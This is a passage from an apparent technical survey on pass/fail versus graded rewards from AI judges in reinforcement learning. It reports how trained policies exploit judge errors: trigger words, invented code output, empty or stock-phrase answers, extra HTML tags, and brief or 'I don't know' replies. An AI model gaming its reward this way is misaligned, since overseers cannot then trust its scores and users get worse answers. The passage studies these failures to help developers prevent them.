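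The analogy has limits. Weitzman assumed that the regulator can measure emissions accurately, whereas a judge makes errors that a policy may learn to exploit. His cap also applies to a total, while a gate usually applies to one answer at a time and so doesn't limit how many bad answers get through. In a live filter, the answer already exists and a penalty can't change it, so the formula at the start of this section is the better guide. One of Weitzman's side remarks carries over well. If an amount is hard to measure but a pass/fail test is easy to run, that alone may be enough reason to use a gate, and this is often the case with unit tests and answer keys.

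The most important limit is that Weitzman compared a cap only with a tax at a fixed rate. In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue that the rate should rise with the harm, and that a tax schedule equal to expected harm is better than a cap even if the regulator is unsure how large the harm is. They treat a cap as an extreme tax, zero below the line and infinite above it. Weitzman kept to simple rules because complicated ones are hard to write and follow, but a reward function can have any curve with almost no extra effort. Kaplow and Shavell's argument favors a weight whose penalty follows the expected harm and jumps only where the harm does. But it depends on knowing the expected harm, and a miscalibrated judge would give the policy the wrong schedule.

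### When a penalty can replace a limit

A developer can build a limit into training as a constraint or try to get the same result with a penalty. Suppose *x* is the amount of risky detail in an answer, from 0 to 1, the loss of usefulness is (1 − *x*)², and the limit is *x* ≤ 0.3. Under the limit, the best answer has *x* = 0.3. With a penalty of *c* per unit of detail, training minimizes (1 − *x*)² + *cx*, which gives *x* = 1 − *c*/2. A penalty of 1.4 therefore gives the same answer as the limit. A penalty of 1 gives *x* = 0.5, which breaks the limit, and a penalty of 2 removes all the detail. The penalty that matches the limit, here 1.4, is called the **Lagrange multiplier**. One exists for most convex problems, in which each further reduction in risk reduces usefulness by at least as much as the one before.

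Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example where no penalty works. The loss is cos *x*, the harm is sin *x*, and *x* runs from 0 to π/2. If the limit on harm is 0.5, the best permitted point is *x* = π/6, with a loss of 0.87. But for any penalty below 1, training goes to *x* = π/2, where harm is at its maximum of 1. For any penalty above 1, it goes to *x* = 0, where harm is zero and the loss is 1. This happens because the trade-off curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from low loss and low harm. Halving the maximum harm loses 87 percent of the usefulness, and removing the rest loses only the remaining 13 percent, so one extreme or the other always beats the middle. Something similar could happen with answers that become nearly useless when they leave out a few risky details. At a penalty of exactly 1 the two extremes tie, and a policy could meet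 the limit on average by giving the most harmful answer half the time, but this doesn't work if every answer has to meet the limit.

Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can be expensive. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search that took seven full training runs to make a network use half of its parameters. In another test, they wanted a classifier's average prediction for one class to reach 70 percent. None of 20 penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a point of the target. They then let the penalty adjust itself during training:

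new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (current level − limit))

The penalty λ rises while the model is over the limit and falls while it is under. The model reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes. Its accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 74 percent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target, although a finer search might have found a better fixed penalty. The method can oscillate. As with fixed penalties, a model that meets the limit on its training data may still break it on new data.

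A penalty that applies only to the amount over the limit is safer than one that applies to the whole quantity, and if it is large enough, it can match a hard limit exactly. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) tested this on heating and cooling systems that had to keep buildings comfortable. Weights of 10,000 and 100,000 came within 0.2 percent of the hard limit's score. A weight of 3,000 saved 3 percent on energy and carbon but produced six times the loss of comfort, and a weight of 1,000 made the requirement practically ineffective. On 48 new buildings, a weight of 10,000 scored 3.9 percent worse than the hard limit, while 100,000 still matched it.

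A system can meet a limit on average and still break it in many individual runs. *Green SARC* (2026) simulated AI agents with a fixed budget and unpredictable costs. A penalty tuned to hit the budget on average overspent in 91.5 percent of runs, while a gate that checked the remaining budget never overspent and used 99.9 percent of it. The comparison favors the gate because the penalty ignored the remaining budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out that if a limit is pooled over many tasks, a policy can break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. They used several kinds of reward to train agents that could see their remaining budget. A fixed negative reward for overspending generally led to the best compliance, while a gradual penalty most often led to the most tasks completed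 within a given budget.

### Questions for the designer

A designer should ask whether the harm is reversible. A weight suits errors that average out, such as slightly clumsy wording in a few training answers. It suits irreversible harms less well, because good answers elsewhere don't make up for them. Those harms favor a gate with a low threshold, but false rejections can also do irreversible harm, as when a filter blocks urgent medical advice.

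The decision to use a gate also depends on whether later evidence can correct an error. If scores are weighted, other judges can outvote a wrong one. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that, with perfect calibration, leaving out a judge never improves the combined estimate, even if that judge is usually wrong. A gate early in the pipeline removes items before anyone can collect more evidence, and the developer won't find its false rejections without sampling what it removed. A gate at the last step loses less because no more evidence is coming, and a design with human review can hold uncertain cases for reviewers.

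The choice between a gate and a weight also depends on whether the judged party can adapt. Once an answer passes a gate, the policy gains nothing by raising its score further, which limits the pressure to exploit the judge. But the policy can learn to produce answers that barely pass, and an answer that passes by exploiting a single error in the judge gets full credit. A weight keeps rewarding higher scores, so it encourages both real improvement and exploitation for longer.

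Poor calibration is a bigger problem for a weight than for a gate, because a developer can use labels to set the gate's threshold. If the scores are only roughly reliable, grouping them into a few bands may be a good compromise, since Altman and Royston note that dividing a measurement into four or five groups can lose very little information.

Finally, someone may have to explain the decision, and a fixed threshold is easy to state and apply consistently. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* defends preset thresholds in a hospital risk score on these grounds, and adds that continuous models can be unstable when fitted to few cases. Ramirez and colleagues argue that thresholds also help with accountability, because anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, while a developer can quietly relax a requirement by lowering a penalty and calling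 it tuning. A threshold is hardest to defend to a student who has just missed it. A weighted mark avoids that problem, but the student can't check it without knowing all the weights.

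## How wrong verdicts steer reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a gate sets the reward, so each answer earns 1 or 0. Every judge gets some verdicts wrong, but a single wrong verdict has little effect because each update adds up the verdicts on hundreds or thousands of answers. The damage depends on the combined effect of the errors and on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

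### From two error rates to one number

Suppose a judge has a false acceptance rate *a* and a false rejection rate *b*. A bad answer gets an average reward of *a*, and a good answer gets 1 − *b*. The difference in reward is 1 − *a* − *b*, which is Youden's index, *J*.

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share *p* of the policy's answers are bad, the mean is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) + *pa* = 1 − *b* − *Jp*

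After the subtraction, a good answer has an average advantage of *Jp* and a bad one has −*J*(1 − *p*). With a perfect judge, these would be *p* and −(1 − *p*). On average, then, the judge's errors only multiply both advantages by *J*.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. For rewards of 1 and 0 with mean *q*, σ is √(*q*(1 − *q*)), so the average gap in advantage between good and bad answers is *J*/σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this result and builds a theory of training on it.

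Take the two MATH-500 judges from the section on measurement: the rule checker, which makes only false rejections (*J* = 0.896), and the language-model verifier, which makes both kinds of error (*J* = 0.502). In large groups, the formula gives these gaps:

| Share of bad answers | Perfect judge | Rule checker | Language-model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
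| 10% | 3.33 | 2.27 | 1.23 |

When half the answers are bad, the rule checker keeps about 90 percent of the perfect judge's signal and the verifier about 51 percent, close to their values of *J*. False acceptances weaken the signal most on hard problems. When 90 percent of answers are bad, the verifier keeps only 31 percent of the signal, because it accepts more than three bad answers for every good one. False rejections weaken the signal most on easy problems, where most answers are good. The rule checker wrongly rejects a tenth of those good answers, so it keeps only 68 percent.

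### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad and colleagues use this gap to predict how the share of bad answers changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer, the rate of change is

−η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything here except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is above zero, the share of bad answers falls towards zero. If *J* is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If *J* is below zero, the policy learns in reverse until nearly all its answers are bad. Progress is also slow when *p* is close to 0 or 1, and a policy that never writes a good answer can't learn from even a perfect judge.

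On this theory, errors that leave *J* above zero slow learning but don't change its final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that a judge with a *J* of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. Judging by the table above, this estimate is about right when half the answers are bad, but too optimistic for the verifier on hard problems.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran unit tests to get the true verdict on each program, then flipped some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

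| *J* | False acceptance | False rejection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted, but the reversal at *J* = −0.1 was much faster than such a small *J* implies. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and scored zero even when they were on the right track. This would have pushed *J* down further.

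The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the formula helps to explain why. At the start of training, 87 percent of answers are bad, so false acceptances add more noise than false rejections. In large groups, the signal would be 2.3 times as strong for the judge whose only errors are false rejections. For the groups of eight used here, I estimate that the advantage is only about 25 percent, after correcting for groups that earn no reward at all. Late in training, when most answers are good, the order should reverse.

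The runs stopped while there were still gaps in accuracy between noisy and clean training, so the experiment doesn't show that the two end at the same accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes such gaps by training two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with increasing numbers of answers per problem. The gap persisted, and each increase helped less than the one before. More answers per problem are not the same as more training steps, so the theory could still be right, but a developer can't count on more computation to recover the lost accuracy. In these runs, false rejections did more damage than false acceptances, the opposite of what happened in the coding runs. The reason may be that the GSM8K problems are easier, since small models get many more of them right.

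The theory itself predicts a lasting loss when training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, as many pipelines do. The policy then settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty, and a lower *J* means a weaker pull. Suppose half the answers are bad at the start, and the penalty is set so that training with a perfect judge stops at 7 percent bad. With a judge that makes each kind of error 25 percent of the time, Rad and colleagues' equation puts the stopping point at about 18 percent, and further training wouldn't lower it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with such a penalty and a fixed training budget in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

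### Random errors cancel and shared errors add up

All of this assumes **random errors**, which depend only on whether the answer is good or bad. Real judges mostly make **systematic errors**, which depend on other features of the question or answer, such as format, length or a particular word.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* compared how far wrong verdicts turn the training update off course when the errors are random and when they follow a shared rule. It measured the cosine between the actual update and the one correct verdicts would give, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With 20 percent of verdicts flipped at random, the estimated cosine was 1.011, which is 1 within sampling error. When the same share was flipped by a rule based on answer length, the cosine was 0.287, or about 73 degrees off course.

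Flipping 20 percent of verdicts at random shrinks the average update to 0.6 of its proper size, which equals *J*. It also adds noise, which shrinks relative to the signal as the batch grows. Errors that follow a shared rule grow as fast as the signal, so increasing the batch size doesn't remove them. A wrong verdict on one problem has little effect even on how the policy answers that problem, because all problems share the policy's parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own answers accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in how the policy answered it.

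Policies can therefore learn even when many verdicts are wrong, provided the errors are random. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40 percent of questions, which gives a *J* of 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5 to 72 percent on MATH-500, compared with 76 percent without flips. When 50 percent of the rewards were flipped, making *J* zero, the model learned nothing.

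The effect of flipped verdicts also depends on how they are grouped. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained policies on short Python problems, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. Inverting every verdict in a random 10 percent of groups lowered the best result during training by 0.5 points for one model and 1.5 for another. Inverting the verdicts on a random 10 percent of individual answers lowered it by nearly 4 points for both. The average signal shrinks equally in the two cases, so *J* doesn't explain the difference. Each figure comes from at most three runs, and some from only one.

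### Errors that a policy can exploit

A false acceptance does the most harm when the policy can produce it reliably. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied these exploitable errors by adding faults to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. Because they still had the perfect checker, they could track the policy's real accuracy as well as its reward.

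| Fault in the checker | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors of either kind | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with a certain programming word | Collapse |

The false rejections did little lasting harm, because the policy learned to use another format and then received correct verdicts. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected correct answers written in English, and the policy switched to Chinese.

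The polite word led to a plateau because the policy could add it to an otherwise normal answer. Once every answer contained the word, every answer earned a reward of 1, so the policy had nothing left to learn from. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy stopped at 64 percent, compared with 86 percent under the perfect checker. The programming word did more damage because the policy answered differently when using it. The policy wrote code, invented the code's output and gave that as its answer. This earned full reward, so training pushed the policy away from doing the arithmetic, and accuracy fell below 1 percent.

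A judge's error rates before training can't reveal this danger. Suppose a checker's only fault is that it accepts any answer containing a certain word, and 1 percent of bad answers contain it. The false acceptance rate is 1 percent and *J* is 0.99, which predicts nearly perfect learning. If the policy learns to use the word every time, the false acceptance rate rises to 100 percent and *J* falls to zero. A checker with a higher error rate can even be safer than one with a lower rate. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer caused a plateau, while one that accepted them on only one side caused a collapse.

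The size of the damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the policy produced it before training. A trigger that worked only half the time brought too little extra reward for the policy to exploit. A developer can estimate both quantities by sampling answers from the policy before training and comparing the rewards of those with and without a suspected trigger. This only works for triggers the developer has thought of.

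Policies also learn to exploit judge errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language-model judge accepted answers that consisted of a stock opening phrase, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became that phrase. In another, 5 of 10 training runs against a yes/no judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which could pass.

### Systematic errors that stay harmless

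Some systematic false acceptances are hard to exploit. For example, a weak set of unit tests accepts the same wrong program every time, but that program is usually no use on other problems. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether such errors harm training, and registered the main analyses before collecting the data. Two groups of training runs used the same model, 250 Python problems and amount of computation. Rewards came from the original tests in one group (about three per problem) and from newer tests in the other (about 100 per problem).

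After 400 steps, the policies trained on the original tests were only 0.2 points behind on new problems, and the analysis ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95 percent confidence. But the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, so a developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the policy.

Only part of the inflation came from wrong programs. Zhang checked the 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the newer ones, and confirmed that about 48 percent were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the newer tests. The wrong programs were varied, their share didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote similar ones. The policy had apparently kept making some of its old mistakes, without learning a new way to exploit the tests. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. All three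 models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable policy might find a weakness that many test sets share.

Before training, a check that required little compute predicted where the errors would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed only the original tests. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false acceptances that later earned rewards. Developers can use such a check to decide which tests to repair first.

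### Llama, Qwen and the limits of *J*

Even with random errors, *J* doesn't always predict the result. Lv and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were flipped. *J* was 0.4, so the theory predicted only slower learning.

The collapse may occur because Llama's learning signal is weaker to begin with. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* split a batch of problems in half and compared the updates from the two halves, using correct verdicts for both. The cosine similarity between the two updates was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.44 for Llama-3.1-8B, even though the Llama batch was larger. A signal that varies this much from one set of problems to the next can shrink less before noise dominates it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

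The exception matters because most of the other evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few used models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Qwen models can also improve for reasons unrelated to the judge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29 from correct ones. Random rewards have a *J* of zero and should not improve a model, and Llama models indeed gained little or got worse. One explanation is that training strengthened the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 55 percent of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 4 percent. Researchers still disagree about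 the cause, but a Qwen model's progress on an old mathematics benchmark is weak evidence that a judge is good enough.

### Few false acceptances or the highest *J*?

Developers can often trade one kind of error for the other, for example by making a judge stricter. Plesner and colleagues advise them to favor **precision**, the share of accepted answers that are good, even if the judge then rejects more good answers. Their evidence came from two language-model judges that predicted whether programs would pass unit tests. Both recognized more than 90 percent of the passing programs, but the smaller judge accepted many more failing ones. The policy trained with the smaller judge reached a pass rate of 70 percent, compared with 87 percent with the larger judge and 90 percent with the real tests.

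The larger judge was also more accurate overall, so its *J* was probably higher too, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The random flips can't separate them either, because the two error rates were always equal.

Rad and colleagues' results show that precision alone is a poor guide when errors are random. One judge made no false acceptances but rejected 70 percent of good programs. Its precision was perfect, and the policy trained with it solved 16.0 percent of problems. The judge with a *J* of 0.7 accepted a fifth of bad programs. If the training problems were about as hard as the test problems, about 60 percent of the programs it accepted at the start of training were wrong, yet its policy solved 18.6 percent of problems. But Rad and colleagues also warn that false acceptances are often the more damaging error when *J* is the same, so the two groups disagree less than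 their main advice suggests.

The choice depends mainly on whether the policy can exploit the false acceptances. If it can't, a developer should aim for a high *J* and lean towards strictness when the policy fails most problems. But if the policy can exploit them, even a rare type of false acceptance may become common enough to dominate training, so the developer should accept many false rejections to avoid it. A developer who doesn't know should treat a language-model judge's false acceptances as exploitable until a trial run suggests otherwise.

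Reducing false rejections can still improve training. *TinyV* adds a small language model that gives a second opinion whenever a rule checker rejects an answer. Gupta and Joshi report that this improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 percent slower. They also note that the small model's false acceptance rate is unknown, and whether the second opinion helps depends on that rate. If the MATH-500 rule checker used the language-model verifier from the start of this section as its backup, and their errors were independent, false rejections would fall from 10.4 to 1.7 percent. But false acceptances would rise from 0 to 33.6 percent, and *J* would drop from 0.90 to 0.65. A backup that accepted the same correct answers would raise *J* only if its false acceptance rate were below 8.7 percent.

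Another approach is to use only the reliable verdicts. A program that fails a valid unit test is wrong, but one that passes may still contain a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains the policy away from rejected answers and treats accepted ones as unlabelled, so a false acceptance earns no direct reward. However, this gives the policy examples of what to avoid but none of what to write instead.

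## Choosing pass/fail or graded rewards

Most of the policies in the previous section were trained on rewards from a gate. A developer can also use a judge's probability or rating directly as the reward, which makes the judgment a weight. Few experiments isolate the effect of this choice, because most studies that change the form of the reward also change the judge.

### One judge, two forms of reward

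Lee and colleagues varied only the form of the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with the two rewards from the first section, a graded reward equal to 1 minus Jev's probability of harm and a pass/fail version with a threshold of 0.5. Both sets of runs used 300 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt.

The researchers then counted confident misses, here meaning harmful responses that Jev passed with at least 93 percent confidence. Qwen3Guard decided which responses were harmful, and a general language model, gpt-oss-120b, gave a second opinion. Neither affected the rewards. The table shows confident misses as a share of all responses to harmful prompts, early and late in training:

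| Reward | Qwen3Guard, first 50 steps | Qwen3Guard, steps 150–299 | gpt-oss, first 50 steps | gpt-oss, steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 1.48% | 0.54% | 0.70% | 0.44% |
| Probability, run 2 | 1.74% | 1.30% | 1.12% | 0.72% |
| Pass/fail, run 1 | 2.41% | 3.93% | 1.42% | 1.98% |
| Pass/fail, run 2 | 2.00% | 3.74% | 1.49% | 2.16% |

Confident misses fell with the probability reward and rose with the pass/fail reward. Measured by Qwen3Guard's verdicts, the rises of 1.5 and 1.7 points were statistically significant. An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed them, since both rewards made the model safer overall. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded against the original model 28.7 percent of the time. After training, they succeeded 4.0 and 15.3 percent of the time in the two probability runs, and 16.3 and 16.7 percent in the two pass/fail runs.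 Attacks in the second run of each reward had similar success rates.

The evidence is thin. It comes from two runs per form on a single model. The rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, about a tenth of the harmful prompts, and gpt-oss's labels showed no significant change on those. In two further probability runs, people reviewed 18 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labeled unsafe, and judged only 2 harmful. The pass/fail runs had no such review, so some of the rise may consist of harmless responses. The result is a good reason to try the probability first, but it doesn't show that pass/fail rewards generally have this effect.

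### Why pass/fail rewards run out of signal

In the pass/fail runs, all eight responses to a harmful prompt earned the same reward in 92 percent of groups, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. Under the probability reward, this happened in 70 to 75 percent of groups, so the policy learned from three to four times as many.

Lee and colleagues also point to the size of the remaining signals, but size is a poor explanation for the rise in confident misses. Early in training, the rewards in an informative group had a standard deviation of about 0.41 with pass/fail rewards and only 0.06 with probability rewards. Their training software removed this difference by dividing each group's rewards by the group's standard deviation.

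A likelier explanation is that a pass/fail reward gives all passing answers the same reward. Suppose seven of the eight responses are refusals that Jev gives a 0.01 probability of harm, and the eighth is a harmful answer that it gives 0.06. Jev wrongly passes the eighth answer with 94 percent confidence. Under pass/fail, all eight responses get a reward of 1. Under the probability reward, the refusals get 0.99 and the harmful answer gets 0.94, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. The policy learns to avoid the harmful answer even though Jev passed it, because Jev gave it a higher probability of harm than the refusals.

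The researchers didn't test this explanation, and scarce signals don't always have the same effect. In other runs, GPT-4o-mini gave a yes/no verdict on every response to a harmful prompt, and 85 to 88 percent of groups carried no signal. Confident misses rose on Llama, though not significantly, and fell slightly on Qwen2.5-7B.

Partial credit is another way to create differences within a group. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) splits an instruction into a checklist and rewards the share of items that a language-model judge marks as satisfied. Two answers that would both fail a strict test can then earn different rewards. But incomplete answers also earn credit. If four of five items are easy, a policy can earn 0.8 on every answer without attempting the fifth.

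### What normalization does to size

As the section on measurement showed, GRPO can turn a gap of 0.1 between two answers' scores into advantages of +1 and −1. In a group of two, any gap produces these same advantages, because each score lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives +0.71 and −0.71 whatever the size of the gap.

In a group of two, a graded score only determines which answer ranks higher. Scoring errors that preserve the order make no difference, but an error that reverses it has its full effect, however small the gap between the scores. A pass/fail reward differs only in that it produces a tie when both answers pass or both fail.

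In a larger group, the relative spacing of the scores still matters, but the division limits how far one answer can stand out. No advantage in a group of *n* answers can exceed √(*n* − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. The harmful answer in the example above reached that limit with a gap of 0.05 and would have had the same advantage if Jev had given it a 0.99 probability of harm.

### Meaningless differences near the top of the scale

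The same amplification is the main argument against graded rewards. Suppose a judge scores eight equally good answers on a ten-point scale and, by chance, gives seven of them a 9 and one an 8. The answer with the 8 gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as the harmful answer. A gate at 5 would pass all eight and leave the policy unchanged.

Language-model judges often produce differences like this. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale, and at least one in five differed from the judge's most common rating for the same response.

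Judges also produce many ties, so a graded scale can be much coarser than it looks. Landesberg asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. Two answers of similar quality to the same prompt tied 66.5 percent of the time, although their true scores tied only 16.1 percent of the time. When Landesberg asked the model to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent. The model could often tell apart answers that it had scored the same. On pairs that had tied despite a true difference in quality, it picked a winner 97.9 percent of the time when comparing directly and was right in 78.5 percent of cases.

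Landesberg tested the selection of finished answers, not training, so the benefit for reinforcement learning is uncertain. Direct comparison also requires more judgments, since eight answers need only eight ratings but form 28 possible pairs.

Before choosing a graded reward, a developer can have the judge rate a few hundred groups of answers several times. If the scores of different answers in a group vary no more than repeated scores of the same answer, the differences in reward will be mostly noise. Averaging several ratings reduces that noise, and so does rounding scores to a scale that the judge uses consistently.

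### From overoptimization to bounded rewards

Random differences in a judge's scores slow learning, but consistent ones can change what the policy learns. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. The bias might be a preference for long answers, or for answers that claim to be correct. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias part of the score. A graded reward continues to reward such increases even after the policy's answers are good enough to pass.

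The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. In reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

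*d*(α − β log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and any training beyond that point makes the answers worse. Larger reward models reached higher peaks. A penalty on KL divergence slowed the policy's movement, but it didn't produce better answers at a given distance.

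Later developers often dropped that penalty when a rule checker supplied the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that dropping it with a language-model judge can sharply reduce accuracy. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics, using scores from 1 to 5 from a judge of the same size that could see the correct answer. Without a penalty, the policy learned to raise its score by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and its accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. With a KL penalty, accuracy reached 55.5 percent. It reached 67.8 percent when the researchers instead penalized large gradients, which steers training away from places where a small change in the policy sharply changes the reward. With a rule checker and no penalty, accuracy reached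 72.9 percent, but this changed both the judge and the form of reward.

A KL penalty can fail completely if the judge sometimes makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied errors with **heavy tails**, where extreme scores are rare but not vanishingly rare. Suppose that after training, 1 percent of a policy's answers earn a mistaken score of 1,000, which adds about 10 points to the average reward. If one in a million of the original model's answers were like this, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, so a penalty hardly discourages the change. With a light tail, such as an exponential one, the original model's probability of writing such an answer would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the same change would produce a divergence of about 10.

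Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model and no gain in usefulness. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, so this is a risk to check for rather than a known fault of current judges.

A bounded reward removes this risk. If rewards range from 0 to 1, changing 1 percent of the answers adds at most 0.01 to the average. Pass/fail rewards and probabilities are already bounded, and a developer can bound a reward model's score *r* by converting it to 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also limits the effect of an extreme score, but one such score leaves the other answers in the group with almost identical normalized scores.

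Bounding a reward doesn't prevent ordinary exploitation. The judge in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment could give at most 5, and the policy still learned to earn high scores with wrong answers. Training can also still push a policy toward small gains near the top of the range if it divides by the standard deviation. For example, reward-model scores of 5 and 7 become bounded rewards of 0.993 and 0.999, which in a group of two produce advantages of −1 and +1.

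### What direct comparisons have found

The largest gains from graded rewards outside safety come from exam questions. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on college questions from at least 48 subjects. A language-model judge compared each answer with an expert's and output 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. The pass/fail reward was that output, and the graded reward was based on the probability the judge assigned to it. Across two judges and three training algorithms, the graded reward did better in four of six comparisons and raised accuracy by an average of 1.7 points. In the best case, accuracy was 31.2 percent with the graded reward and 27.3 percent with the pass/fail one.

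Pass/fail and graded rewards were never more than a point apart on school mathematics. Su and colleagues suggest that the judge was so confident in this subject that its probabilities were nearly 0 or 1, which made the graded rewards almost pass/fail. In both subjects, the final grader was one of the two training judges and had been used to train the other, so it might have missed answers that exploited its weaknesses.

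The same study shows how badly a graded reward can perform when it measures the wrong thing. A pass/fail rule checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response, while a graded reward measured the word overlap between the two, which penalized correct answers for containing extra words. With one algorithm, the graded version scored 41.7 percent on mathematics, compared with 43.4 percent for the untrained model and 57.2 percent for the pass/fail version.

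Ratings from a strong judge usually trained better policies than its true/false verdicts, as discussed in the section on measurement. With the weaker judge that Zhang and colleagues tested, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons. The largest gain with either judge was about 3 points out of 100. Each answer's reward combined true/false verdicts on several criteria, so even those verdicts produced a graded reward. The study therefore compares fine grades with coarse ones rather than a soft weight with a hard gate.

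The strongest case for pass/fail comes from factual accuracy. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, rewarded a model with 1 if a judge found no contradiction between its response and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The graded alternative, VeriScore, was the share of a response's claims that the documents supported. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Win rate in general chat |
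|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Pass/fail | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Both rewards reduced errors, but VeriScore also made the model less helpful. With VeriScore, the model raised its share of supported claims by adding irrelevant facts and statements too general to be wrong. With the pass/fail reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but its number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

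This comparison changes both the judge's question and the form of the reward, so Chen and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a threshold of 0.5, and the policy still became less helpful. A response could pass with half of its claims unsupported, so the gate did little to enforce accuracy. In the second, they kept the retrieved documents and the judge from the pass/fail reward but asked for a rating from 0 to 10. The policy learned to write in styles that the judge scored higher. This second test is nearly the reverse of the Jev experiment, since the same judge did better with a pass/fail reward.

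Pass/fail rewards can also be exploited with very short responses, which contain little that could be false. With a weak KL penalty, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The reward also gave full credit for "I don't know", and the trained model gave that answer to 55 percent of the questions in one test. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22 to 40 percent.

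| Study | What the graded score measured | Form that did better |
|---|---|---|
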